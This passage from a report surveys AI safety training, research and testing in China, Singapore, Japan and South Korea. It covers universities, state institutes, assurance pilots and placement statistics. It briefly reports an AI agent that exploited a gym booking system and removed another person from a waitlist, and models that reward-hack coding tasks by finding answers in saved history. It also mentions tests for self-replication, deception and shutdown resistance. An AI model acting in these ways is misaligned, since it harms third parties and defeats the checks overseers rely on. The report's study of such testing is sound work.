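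A doctoral student who joins a safety group at a Chinese university gets a supervisor, colleagues and computers, usually for several years. That largely avoids the shortage of mentors that WhiteBox faced. But the student has less freedom, because supervisors need papers and grants and choose topics accordingly. The podcast host says that a few unusual people in the United States can persuade one rich donor to support an unpopular idea for a decade, but a student in Beijing would struggle to do that.

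### Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan

Tsinghua University in Beijing has the most visible plans for training. On 21 July 2026 it announced the opening of the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub, along with an international research symposium. A podcast host attended the launch at the university's College of AI, where speakers said they wanted to match Constellation, a shared workspace for safety researchers in Berkeley, and LISA in London. They also mentioned the Singapore AI Safety Hub and counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. They planned to send students abroad and bring foreign residents to Beijing. If those residencies go ahead, they will be Tsinghua's closest equivalent to a Western fellowship.

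The College of AI's dean is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about advanced AI. Yao also leads the institute that runs the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the class as a source of recruits for leading AI start-ups and research institutions. Although its students have a teacher who takes extinction seriously, many of them will go on to make AI more powerful, which was also Chris Leong's worry about free bootcamps in Singapore.

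Tsinghua trains policy researchers too. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, leads a Tsinghua institute that studies AI rules in China and abroad. Xue is also dean of the Schwarzman Scholars master's programme, but about 80% of its students come from outside China, so it is a minor route for Chinese researchers.

Peking University's safety work includes FlagSafe, a set of tools for testing large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, released it in May 2026 with Peking and several other institutions. FlagSafe combines projects on attacking models, defending them and studying their internal workings, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). A doctoral student could spend a year building one such tool, far longer than any bootcamp allows.

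Junior staff at an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai write about international policy. For example, two research assistants, Liu and Yuan (2026), explain the findings of more than 100 experts to the centre's readers in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. Their work is similar to the policy briefs that students write in Manila, except that Liu and Yuan have posts at a research centre.

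### The state-backed institutes

The Shanghai AI Laboratory mainly exists to support China's AI industry and make technical advances. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus, although it has done a good deal of relevant work, including SALAD-Bench, a set of questions for measuring whether a model will assist with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. A junior researcher there can therefore work on safety next to people building large models, which few independent groups in Asia can offer. However, managers can move the same researcher to capability work when a new model is late.

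In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a joint framework for managing the risks of advanced models, along with results from their own tests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing those risks. Writing such a document teaches skills that a bootcamp rarely covers, such as deciding which test result should stop a release.

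Singer and colleagues say that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance acts as the city's safety institute and appears to test Chinese models. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction. Shanghai's government also set up a safety laboratory in July 2024, but Concordia AI's review of that year, *AI Safety in China*, found no news of its activity after the launch.

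The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, needs people for more routine testing. It invited companies to register for a new round of model tests in 2026, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Its staff do more AI assurance than original research, and someone who learns to run the tests there could plausibly move to an AI company or private testing firm.

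### Independent courses

China also has an independent community that teaches AI safety. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that they built one of the largest AI safety communities in the country and that their students often already work at AI laboratories. Participants usually train first and then look for a safety job, as WhiteBox graduates had to, but an engineer at a Chinese laboratory can apply the lessons at work immediately if a manager allows it.

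CMLKevin and Sun report that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and that companies see slower development as too costly. The pair want to place their own staff inside the laboratories to find faults in training tasks. In a faulty coding task, for instance, the model may find the answer in the project's saved history and earn its reward without solving the problem. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking partners and donations, which gives them a reason to describe a large gap in safety work, but they also talk to the employees concerned.

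In 2023, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* reported that independent organisers had spent more than five years trying to build a field in China, and added, "I see no field." It blamed a shortage of people who could move between China's technical world and effective altruism, the Western charitable movement behind much early safety work. The judgement was probably too harsh even then, since university researchers were about to publish a good deal. But it does suggest that the field grew mainly through professors taking up the subject, and much less through independent organisers, which helps explain why the universities matter so much.

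### What does Concordia AI do?

Concordia AI connects and informs researchers more than it teaches them. Between May and October 2026, it announced reports, policy briefs and a forum in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, but no course or fellowship. The forum took place at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Its speakers included Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Students in the audience could hear the people who shape the field in China and abroad, but attending a forum does not replace supervision.

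Concordia AI's public database of papers and research groups may be more useful to beginners. A student who wants to study deception by AI can use it to find a professor in China who has published on the subject, then apply to them. Concordia AI also runs a website in Chinese and English that compares 47 advanced models on five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

In October 2026 a delegation of its staff visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff and other employees, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Some of the group's staff also mentor fellows in Singapore.

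### How many papers, and what counts as safety?

Concordia AI's counts have risen quickly:

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A couple | No figure |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

A count like this depends on which papers Concordia AI includes. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers with substantial Chinese authorship about the most advanced models. The topics included making a model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. A paper on bias in a bank's lending software would not qualify, so the criteria are much narrower than the syllabus of India's NPTEL course.

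Monthly output nearly quadrupled in about two years if Concordia AI kept this rule, but some of that increase would come from the counting if it loosened the rule. The database shows only a couple of papers a month in 2023, while the 2024 report gives nearly 15 a month for a period that began late that year. Output may have jumped that winter, or Concordia AI may have changed what it counts. April 2026 was a typical month, since the database shows 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of that year.

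The podcast host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. China would already match them at the low end of that range but be several times behind at the high end, so the estimate is too imprecise to show who publishes more.

None of this shows how many researchers there are, because one researcher can appear on several papers and one paper can have 20 authors. If we assume that each of the 28 groups has 10 to 30 members, including students, they contain 280 to 840 people in total. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main developers each have five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, though ByteDance, which opened a new safety department in 2026, may well have more. Ten companies with teams of five to ten would employ 50 to 100 such people. Most of the workforce is therefore probably at universities,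 and many of its members are students who have yet to choose a career.

### Does the China AI Safety and Development Association train anyone?

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the national safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, but it probably trains nobody directly. Chinese experts launched it at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in discussions abroad and also advised the government. It did not appear set up to test models, as the British institute does.

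The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body that had done little previous work on AI safety. As of June 2025 it had no formal secretariat, and its published address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. An organisation like that has few jobs to offer. India's safety institute is also a network, but its tasks include training.

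The association's later activities also brought senior people together. In 2025 it held the first main session on safety at the World AI Conference. It also reissued safety promises that 17 Chinese companies had made the previous December, although AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the new list. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening meeting on AI and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). The association's members do the training, and they would do it without the association. It benefits students indirectly, because a professor who represents China abroad may find it easier to win grants and attract good applicants.

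China's plans for training people from other countries seem to treat safety as a separate subject. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other departments published a plan for international cooperation on AI. Its eight actions, listed in the Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026), include joint training of digital and AI talent and, separately, cooperation on safety governance. A training course could cover both, but the list doesn't show whether any does.

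### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and translators often cannot tell which an author intends. ChinAI's translator therefore writes "safety/security". For a student, the ambiguity affects which jobs and grants count as safety work.

Chinese officials use the word "safety" very broadly. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark, announced in July 2026, that covers leaks of private data and hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. The term also covers political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample test questions that a body involved in drafting a national standard had helped to write. Some check whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

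The people in charge come from both fields too. Zhou Bowen chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, and its vice-chairs include officials from the police ministry's research institute and from cybersecurity agencies (*AI Safety in China #26*). At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating the risks of the most advanced systems.

A new graduate who takes an *anquan* job at a chatbot company may spend her days making sure that the model avoids forbidden opinions about Taiwan. Some of the methods are also used in research on misuse, but the job would teach her very little about how to detect evaluation awareness. Counting *anquan* jobs therefore greatly overstates the size of China's safety workforce. Concordia AI's selection of papers avoids most of this problem.

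### Money, language and contact

Independent organisers in China find it very hard to raise money. In an October 2026 essay that EconoTimes summarises, Nick Corvino argues that China has little philanthropy for safety research and few full-time jobs outside established institutions. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but the statistics do not show how much went to AI safety, and it could be almost nothing.

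Foreign donors can help only through a slow process. Under China's law on overseas non-profits, a foreign charity must either register an office or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, and the money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account. To pay for a course like WhiteBox's in Beijing, a foreign charity would first need to find a university or other institution willing to take responsibility for it. This requirement again favours established institutions, as Corvino argues.

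Language is a smaller obstacle for technical researchers than for organisers. Chinese researchers already build on Western papers, and the presentations at the Tsinghua launch cited Apollo Research, METR and Britain's institute. The podcast host describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American safety discussions and report on them daily. Readers who rely on the Chinese press get a less complete picture. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, analysed more than 60 mainland sources and found urgent and credible summaries of Western essays that often left out sensitive subjects such as Communist Party control. These omissions affect students of governance much more than students of interpretability.

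Political caution has a similar effect in conversation. One professor who had published extensively on safety had not read *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario of runaway AI, and called it "too political" when the podcast host asked about it.

Senior scientists still meet foreigners fairly freely. Andrew Yao joined Bengio and other researchers in London in 2026 to sign a statement on AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Students have fewer such chances, so the exchanges planned at Tsinghua's hub could matter more than another conference.

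### How many study loss of control?

People who think China has a large safety workforce can point to the 28 groups and growing official interest. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Researchers in China tend to follow official priorities when they apply for grants, so statements like these could draw more students into the subject.

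Sceptics answer that most of this work concerns other dangers. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, published in The Straits Times in September 2026, reported that many people in China see warnings of an AI catastrophe as remote and Western. Many there trust the government to shut AI down if it becomes dangerous. Students who share that view have little reason to spend five years working on how to prevent such a catastrophe.

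Since late 2024, some Chinese researchers have published tests for self-replication, evaluation awareness and deception in AI models, the same kind of research that Neo Research does in Singapore and Apollo Research does in London. In a self-replication test, researchers typically give a model control of a computer and check whether it can start a second working copy of itself.

China probably has hundreds of people working on the safety of advanced models, of whom only a minority study loss of control. In Concordia AI's monthly total, a paper on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison counts the same as a paper on a model that resists shutdown. The database is public, so a few readers could sort the 57 papers from April 2026 by the danger each one studies, in perhaps a week. They would learn more about China's loss-of-control research that way than from the total.

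## How do Singapore, Japan and South Korea use public money to train researchers and testers?

Governments can arrange for trainees to earn doctorates, receive four years' pay and test software on patient records. Volunteers who teach Saturday courses cannot offer the degrees or the pay, and few hospitals would give them the records. Singapore pays for doctorates, research posts and trial tests of commercial AI products. Japan and South Korea each have an AI safety institute whose staff learn largely by doing official work.

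Much public training in AI has little to do with safety. For example, *SCS launches AI skills pathway; IMDA introduces legal sector AI fluency programmes* (Tan, 2026) reports that IMDA, the Singapore agency for digital industry, is offering almost 2,000 technology jobs and training places with more than 20 companies. Those places do not count here, because learning to build a sales chatbot does not teach someone to test one. IMDA's three-year agreement with IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, is a borderline case. *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (Singapore Business Review, 2026) describes training in both AI governance and data protection, and only the first would help anyone manage the risks of an AI system.

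### Doctorates and research posts in Singapore

AI Singapore (2026), a national research programme based at the National University of Singapore (NUS), pays doctoral students up to 6,700 Singapore dollars a month for up to four years, plus tuition. Foreign students get up to 6,300. Both rates are higher than SASH's stipend, although SASH also provides housing.

Most of these students will probably study something other than safety. AI Singapore encourages them to choose one of five themes, and "safe, fair and robust" systems are one of four suggested topics within one theme. Others include learning from small data sets and helping people design things. AI Singapore does not appear to publish how many students choose safety, so outsiders can't tell how many safety researchers the scheme has trained.

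Its rules also favour some kinds of safety research over others. Each student must publish four papers as main author in leading journals or conferences. AI Singapore may turn down applicants whose topic is not fundamental AI, or whose supervisor has published nothing in a top venue for three years. A doctorate in interpretability could easily meet these conditions, but a study of whether a hospital chatbot gives safe advice in Malay would be less likely to, though it would better prepare the student for a job in AI assurance.

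Foreign graduates must then work for two years at companies in Singapore. A private testing firm should qualify, but a government institute or a university might not, because the rule refers to registered companies. A Vietnamese graduate who wanted to join Singapore's AI safety institute might therefore have to work elsewhere first.

AI Singapore has advertised postdoctoral fellowships in AI governance, "broadly understood". It also invited universities to apply for funding through its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025*. Such grants often pay for junior researchers, but AI Singapore counts anything that helps people trust AI as governance, so only some of those posts would involve preventing serious harm.

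### What does Singapore's institute pay for?

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). According to the Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the centre has had a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars since October 2022 and aims to train 100 research and development staff in "digital trust", which also includes ways for companies to share data safely. This is therefore not a target for safety researchers, and the centre does not say how many of the 100 work on AI.

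Its job advertisements are more specific. Nanyang Technological University's *Research Fellow (Computer Science/ Engineering)* offered a post at the centre testing models that handle images or sound as well as text. *Lead Engineer/Engineer, AI Safety and Security, AI R&D, xCyber*, from the home affairs ministry's science agency, HTX, sought AI safety and security engineers until 26 April 2026. People in jobs like these can spend years testing systems, whereas a TARA participant has three weeks for a project.

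The institute has also spent a little on beginners, through the student grant of about 30,000 Singapore dollars that RECAP's organisers mentioned on Manifund. That would support one AI Singapore doctoral student for four and a half months. If the grant paid for one of Jonathan Ng's eight-person cohorts at each of NUS and NTU, it came to about 1,900 Singapore dollars per student. This is a cheap way to find out who is interested, but there is no public record of what the students did next.

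### How do you test a hospital's AI?

AI assurance needs a different mix of skills from research. A researcher may spend a year finding out what causes deceptive behaviour in AI models, while an assurance tester usually has a few weeks to find out whether a product is fit for a particular job and has to work with people who know that job well.

Changi General Hospital in Singapore had built an application that reads reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples. It summarises them and recommends when the patient should come back, following American medical guidelines. Doctors base that decision partly on the number and size of any polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 the hospital worked with SoftServe, a technology consultancy, to test the application. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how they did it:

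| Step | What the hospital and SoftServe did | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Gave priority to wrong facts and to advice that departed from the guidelines | Medicine, and knowing how language models fail |
| Prepare correct answers | Had medical experts label about 100 anonymised past reports | Medicine and data protection |
| Make the output measurable | Changed the application's instructions so that it listed eight facts in a fixed format | Software engineering |
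| Turn the guidelines into code | Wrote a Python program that works out the right recommendation from the facts | Programming and close reading of medical rules |
| Compare the answers | Checked the facts and the recommendation separately against the experts' answers | Test design |
| Interpret the results | Looked for the causes of mismatches and for cases the code had missed | Statistics and medicine |

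The Python program could also catch contradictions, such as the application reporting the size of the largest adenoma (a common type of polyp) after finding none.

Checking the facts separately was useful because the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. If a patient has two reasons to return early and the application misses one, its advice is still correct, so a tester who read only the advice would pass it. Another patient might have only the reason the application tends to miss, and would be told to come back too late.

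The work took the two teams about 30 hours. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the application was. But 100 reports would have been too few to rule out a rare error. If an application makes a certain mistake in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a mistake appears in 1% of reports, a tester who runs 100 tests has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 tests, the number SoftServe suggested for estimating real-world accuracy, the tester would almost certainly see it.

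Professional testers can get this calculation wrong. In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation (2025), the co-founder of a testing company wrote that about 10,000 prompts would give 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The formula gives 63% confidence for 10,000 prompts, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

Someone who has finished ARENA or TARA could probably do the programming for the hospital test after a little practice. They would need a doctor's help to choose the risks and label the reports, and perhaps a statistics course to judge how much the result proves.

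### A pilot with 17 products

The hospital's test was part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, organised it to develop common ways of testing and help a market for testing grow. Seventeen organisations that used AI and 16 specialist testing firms took part. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and Britain.

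The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA asked for an outside tester in every case and for a test of the whole application, because a safe model can still give a customer the wrong answer if it searches the wrong documents. They did not ask to see the results, which probably made companies more willing to join but also means that nobody can compare the firms' work.

Finding realistic test data was difficult for 13 of the 17 pairs. People and language models each helped judge the answers in 13 or 14 of the tests. A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but someone has to write its marking instructions and check a sample of its marks by hand. A newcomer could learn this skill on the job.

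The pilot gave few people much practice, however. A typical test took the two sides 50 to 100 hours in total. Even at 100 hours each, the 17 tests would come to 1,700 hours, or about one person's working year. A few took hundreds of hours, so the total may be closer to two years.

A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) expected testing firms to already have experience in areas such as red-teaming and checking automated scores against human judgement. The sandbox therefore gives skilled firms more practice rather than teaching beginners, though a firm could put a junior employee on a project.

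By May 2026 the pilot and sandbox had probably tested 30 applications in total. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* gives 30 as the total for the sandbox, but it describes 13 new tests, which add up to 30 with the pilot's 17. In one of the new tests, the firm Vulcan examined an internal chatbot at the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, using Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in the Roman alphabet.

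### Testing with other governments

Official testers can also work with their counterparts abroad. In February 2025, Singapore and Japan published a joint report on a test by the international network of AI safety institutes. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (2025) describes how experts from the network tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Korean. The questions covered five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy.

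The models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are now old, but the lesson about method still holds. Human speakers found errors in the automated scoring, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit*. For example, an automated marker might record a refusal because an answer in Telugu starts with an apology, even though the model went on to give the instructions, a mistake a Telugu speaker would notice at once. The testers also concluded that they needed clearer marking rules, since two careful people can disagree about whether a vague answer is harmful.

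The Singapore AISI has since studied with South Korea's institute whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's whether language models mark answers consistently across languages. It also holds workshops and red-teaming contests for other countries in Southeast Asia and the wider region. These events count as assurance training, but the institute does not say how many people have attended or whether any now test AI for a living.

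### Who can a company trust as a tester?

In May 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that companies wanting to test their AI ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" A hospital can't easily answer this from a testing firm's website, because a firm with poor methods may also find fewer faults and write a more favourable report. Teo (2026) announced in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore would accredit private testing firms.

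The AI Verify Foundation launched the scheme on 14 October 2026 and named the first five recognised firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). All five had taken part in the 2025 pilot, so the foundation already knew them.

To assess a firm, the foundation checks its technical claims against official guidance such as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It also looks at the firm's record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts a year. It covers only the kinds of testing that the firm has shown it can do, and does not certify that any product is safe.

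This only partly answers the minister's question. The published criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover competence and financial health but do not mention independence from clients. A firm that depends on one large customer has a reason to go easy on it. The foundation could deal with this by repeating a sample of each firm's tests, though companies might then be less willing to hand over their data.

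The scheme also accredits firms, not individuals. A TARA graduate cannot become an accredited tester by passing an exam, and would have to find a job at one of the accredited firms and learn there. The scheme could still lead to more training if these firms win more work and hire juniors, but it does not require them to take on trainees.

Singapore's other measures help people who already have something to test. On the day of the launch, IMDA published a guide to testing AI agents. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the institute and more than 20 companies and testers contributed to it. Testers identify the risks, design tests, study the results and the agent's activity logs, and keep monitoring the agent after release.

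Testers need to read the logs because an agent can complete its task in an unacceptable way. One agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had completed the task could easily have missed this. Reading logs this closely is a newer skill than marking a chatbot's answers, and courses designed around chatbots may not teach it.

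In February 2025, Singapore also launched a scheme to accredit organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. Auditors check whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, and may never test the model itself. That work suits graduates of governance courses better than people who have spent three months studying transformers. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a separate standard that Singapore has proposed for technical tests, including red-teaming. If other countries adopt it, a tester who trains in Singapore could use the same methods in Jakarta or Tokyo.

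### Japan has money but few testers

Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024, inside a public agency that promotes information technology. The staff and budget figures that follow come from the most detailed account in English, by Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo. Koskinen was seeking money for Japanese non-profits and so had an interest in showing that the institute left gaps.

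In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, but fewer full-time equivalents because some also held other jobs. It aims to reach 60 soon, and the prime minister has asked it to work towards about 200, roughly the size of Britain's institute. Its funding rose from 380 million yen in the 2024 supplementary budget to 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in the 2025 one.

Salaries would use only a small part of the 8.8 billion yen. Koskinen estimates that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs an employer about 9.75 million yen a year. At that rate, 60 people would cost 585 million yen, or 7% of the budget, and 200 people would cost about 2 billion. A supplementary budget does not guarantee money in later years, and officials may have reserved most of it for computers and outside contracts. Still, finding and supervising good people is probably a bigger obstacle to reaching 60 than paying them.

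Supervising new recruits could be especially hard. To grow from 31 to 60 people, the institute would need almost one newcomer for every current staff member. Many current staff are on loan from companies and ministries and will presumably go back. The loans spread knowledge, since an engineer who returns to a carmaker can test its AI. But the institute then has to train a replacement, and its most experienced people may leave just when the new recruits need them.

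So far the institute has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming and an open-source testing tool, but no tests of the most advanced models. That may change, as Ajay, a research engineer at a Tokyo company, describes a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build a system for evaluating such models. Some of Japan's public money therefore goes to training engineers outside the institute. Ajay also teaches ARENA's exercises to more than 20 students in Tokyo, so beginners can learn from someone who works on official testing.

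Ajay thinks Japan needs a clearer strategy before it needs more money, because Singapore attracts researchers who know it wants to lead in verification, while nobody can say what Japan wants from them. Part of Ajay's evidence is that the institute's staff do not appear on panels at major safety events. This is weak evidence, because people can do good work without speaking about it. But the point about attracting researchers is reasonable. An engineer deciding whether to leave a job in London would want to know what she would be testing in three years, and she cannot learn that from a target of 200 staff. The institute gives no grants of its own, so non-profits cannot use its budget to fill the gap.

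### South Korea tests its own models twice a year

South Korea is paying Korean teams to compete to build their own large AI models. Its AI safety institute evaluates every model in the contest for performance and safety every six months, according to an unnamed member of the institute quoted by Ajay. That member believed that very few other institutes test on a fixed cycle like this.

Regular testing is good training because staff find out whether their methods work. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in January and 85% in July. The model may have become less safe, the testers may have written harder questions, or a new automated marker may be stricter. To find out, the testers could put the January questions to the July model and have people mark a sample of the answers. Someone who tests every six months for two years will see four rounds of results, while a participant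 in a short course usually measures a model only once.

The cycle also gives the institute a reason to keep permanent staff, since it can predict when the next batch of models will arrive. Only the safety half of the work counts as assurance; the rest measures how well a model writes Korean or solves equations. The speaker did not say how many people do the testing, how the institute recruits them or whether they come from Korean universities. South Korea's investment in its own models will give many engineers practice in building AI, but they would count as safety staff only if they also worked on preventing harm.

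The testers are also in an awkward position because the government that pays them wants the Korean models to succeed. A junior evaluator who finds a serious fault may be giving her own employer bad news. Publishing the safety results after each round would make serious faults harder to hide and give students in Seoul real test data to learn from.

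## How many participants move into safety work, and at what cost?

The share of trainees in Asia who move into AI safety work is unknown, because hardly any programme has published a count. The best figures come from TARA's first cohort, which met in Sydney and Melbourne. Within a year, 9 of the 15 graduates the organisers traced had found a safety job or a further fellowship. No programme in an Asian city advertises a comparable figure.

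Organisers call this figure a placement rate, and each decides what counts as a placement. It can be a paid job in safety work or a fellowship, which may be another stage of training. SPAR's part-time scheme, for example, can take as little as five hours a week. The table lists jobs and fellowships separately where the organisers did. A dash means that no count appears to be public, not that the count is zero.

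| Programme and cohort | City | Graduates | Traced | Time since course | Safety jobs | Further fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | Sydney, Melbourne | 19 | – | Date of first report | 3, all part-time | 1 |
| Same cohort | Same | 19 | – | 6 months | 29% | 29% |
| Same cohort | Same | 19 | 15 | Within a year | 9 had a job or a fellowship | Included in the 9 |
| TARA, first round of 2026 | Six, including Manila, Singapore and Tokyo | – (about 75 accepted) | – | – | – | – |
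| WhiteBox, first cohort, 2024 | Manila | – (10 began the research phase) | – | – | – | 5 invitations |
| WhiteBox, second cohort, 2024–25 | Manila | – | – | – | – | – |
| Axiom Futures fellowship, 2024 | Bangalore | – | – | – | – | – |
| Impact Academy fellowship | Hosts' locations | – | – | – | – | – |
| ML4Good, 2025 | Singapore | – (14 took part) | – | – | – | – |
| AISA Scholars | Philippines, Indonesia | – | – | – | – | – |
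| AI Governance Accelerator, 2026 | Metro Manila | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | Singapore | Due to finish on 4 December | – | – | – | – |

RECAP is missing because it probably never ran. WhiteBox's retrospective on its first cohort may fill some gaps in its row.

Impact Academy (2024) offered three to six months inside a safety organisation, so every fellow would have had a temporary safety post from the first day. A useful placement rate for the programme would therefore count only fellows who still worked in the field after the placement ended.

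### What did TARA's graduates do next?

The earliest results come from Gardner-Challis and Castaing's report on the course. Four of the 19 participants (21%) had found further work or training in safety. One had accepted a place on a research programme, and three had found part-time safety roles through their projects. Another participant was turning a project into a paper on removing knowledge of bioweapons from language models.

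Six months after the course, TARA reported that 29% had won further competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into safety roles, but it did not say how many people these percentages were based on. Six of the 21 people who started would fit, as would five of 17, four of 14 or two of seven, so each 29% represents between two and six people. The base cannot be the 19 graduates, because five of 19 is 26% and six of 19 is 32%. TARA also didn't say whether anyone was in both groups, so the share with a fellowship, a safety role or both could be anywhere from 29% to about 58%.

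By July 2026, TARA (2026) was advertising that 60% of the 2025 graduates it had surveyed (9 of 15) had secured a fellowship or a safety role within a year. This time it gave the counts, but it merged fellowships and roles into one figure. That figure doesn't show whether the graduates with fellowships at six months had jobs at twelve, which a donor would especially want to know.

Fifteen people is also a very small sample. One way to see how little it can establish is to ask which long-run placement rates are compatible with a result of 60%. If the true rate is *p*, results from groups of 15 will vary around it, and about 95% of them will fall within 1.96 standard errors. The compatible rates are those for which

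|0.60 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ 15 ).

A course whose true placement rate is anywhere from about 36% to about 80% could plausibly place nine of 15 graduates.

The calculation treats the 15 traced graduates as a random sample of all TARA graduates, which they probably are not, because people with a new job are easier to find and more willing to answer a survey. If none of the four untraced graduates had a placement, the rate falls to 9 of 19, or 47%, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 68%. If all four did, it rises to 13 of 19, or 68%. If we also count the two people who dropped out, and assume that neither they nor the four untraced graduates found a placement, the rate is 9 of 21, or 43%.

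Even a precise figure for this cohort would be weak evidence about programmes in Manila or Tokyo, partly because Australians can get British and American work visas more easily. The Australian graduates also had a national AI safety organisation that already ran events and offered career support.

The first round of 2026 should be more informative, because three of the six cities that Kyriacos announced are in Asia. The course was due to end on 13 June, but TARA does not appear to have reported any jobs or fellowships that this group obtained. In its July advertisement, TARA says that 91% of participants were more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. That figure probably includes the new participants, since only 79% of graduates in the 2025 survey were more motivated. It still measures what people intend to do a few weeks after a course they enjoyed.

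A six-month follow-up like the first one would fall in mid-December 2026. If TARA traced all 75 people and 45 had placements, the rate would again be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 49% to 70%. The interval for a single city with a dozen participants would be as wide as before, so TARA would need to pool several rounds to compare Manila with Sydney.

### How good were WhiteBox's forecasts?

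Unusually for a training programme, WhiteBox Research published the probability that it would meet each of its goals, averaging separate estimates from three staff members. The three goals for the first cohort had deadlines in 2024. Each had a follow-up goal for January to May 2025, whose probability assumed that WhiteBox had met the original goal.

| Goal | First cohort's deadline | Forecast | Sequel by May 2025 | Forecast | Chance of both |
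|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve open research problems, or make substantial progress | At least 4 by the end of September | 54% | At least 8 more | 55% | 30% |
| Get fellows into a safety fellowship, job or grant that takes at least half their working time | At least 1 by the end of December | 75% | At least 2 more | 65% | 49% |
| Have fellows spending 10 hours a week on safety study or projects | At least 4 by the end of December | 79% | At least 4 more | 89% | 70% |

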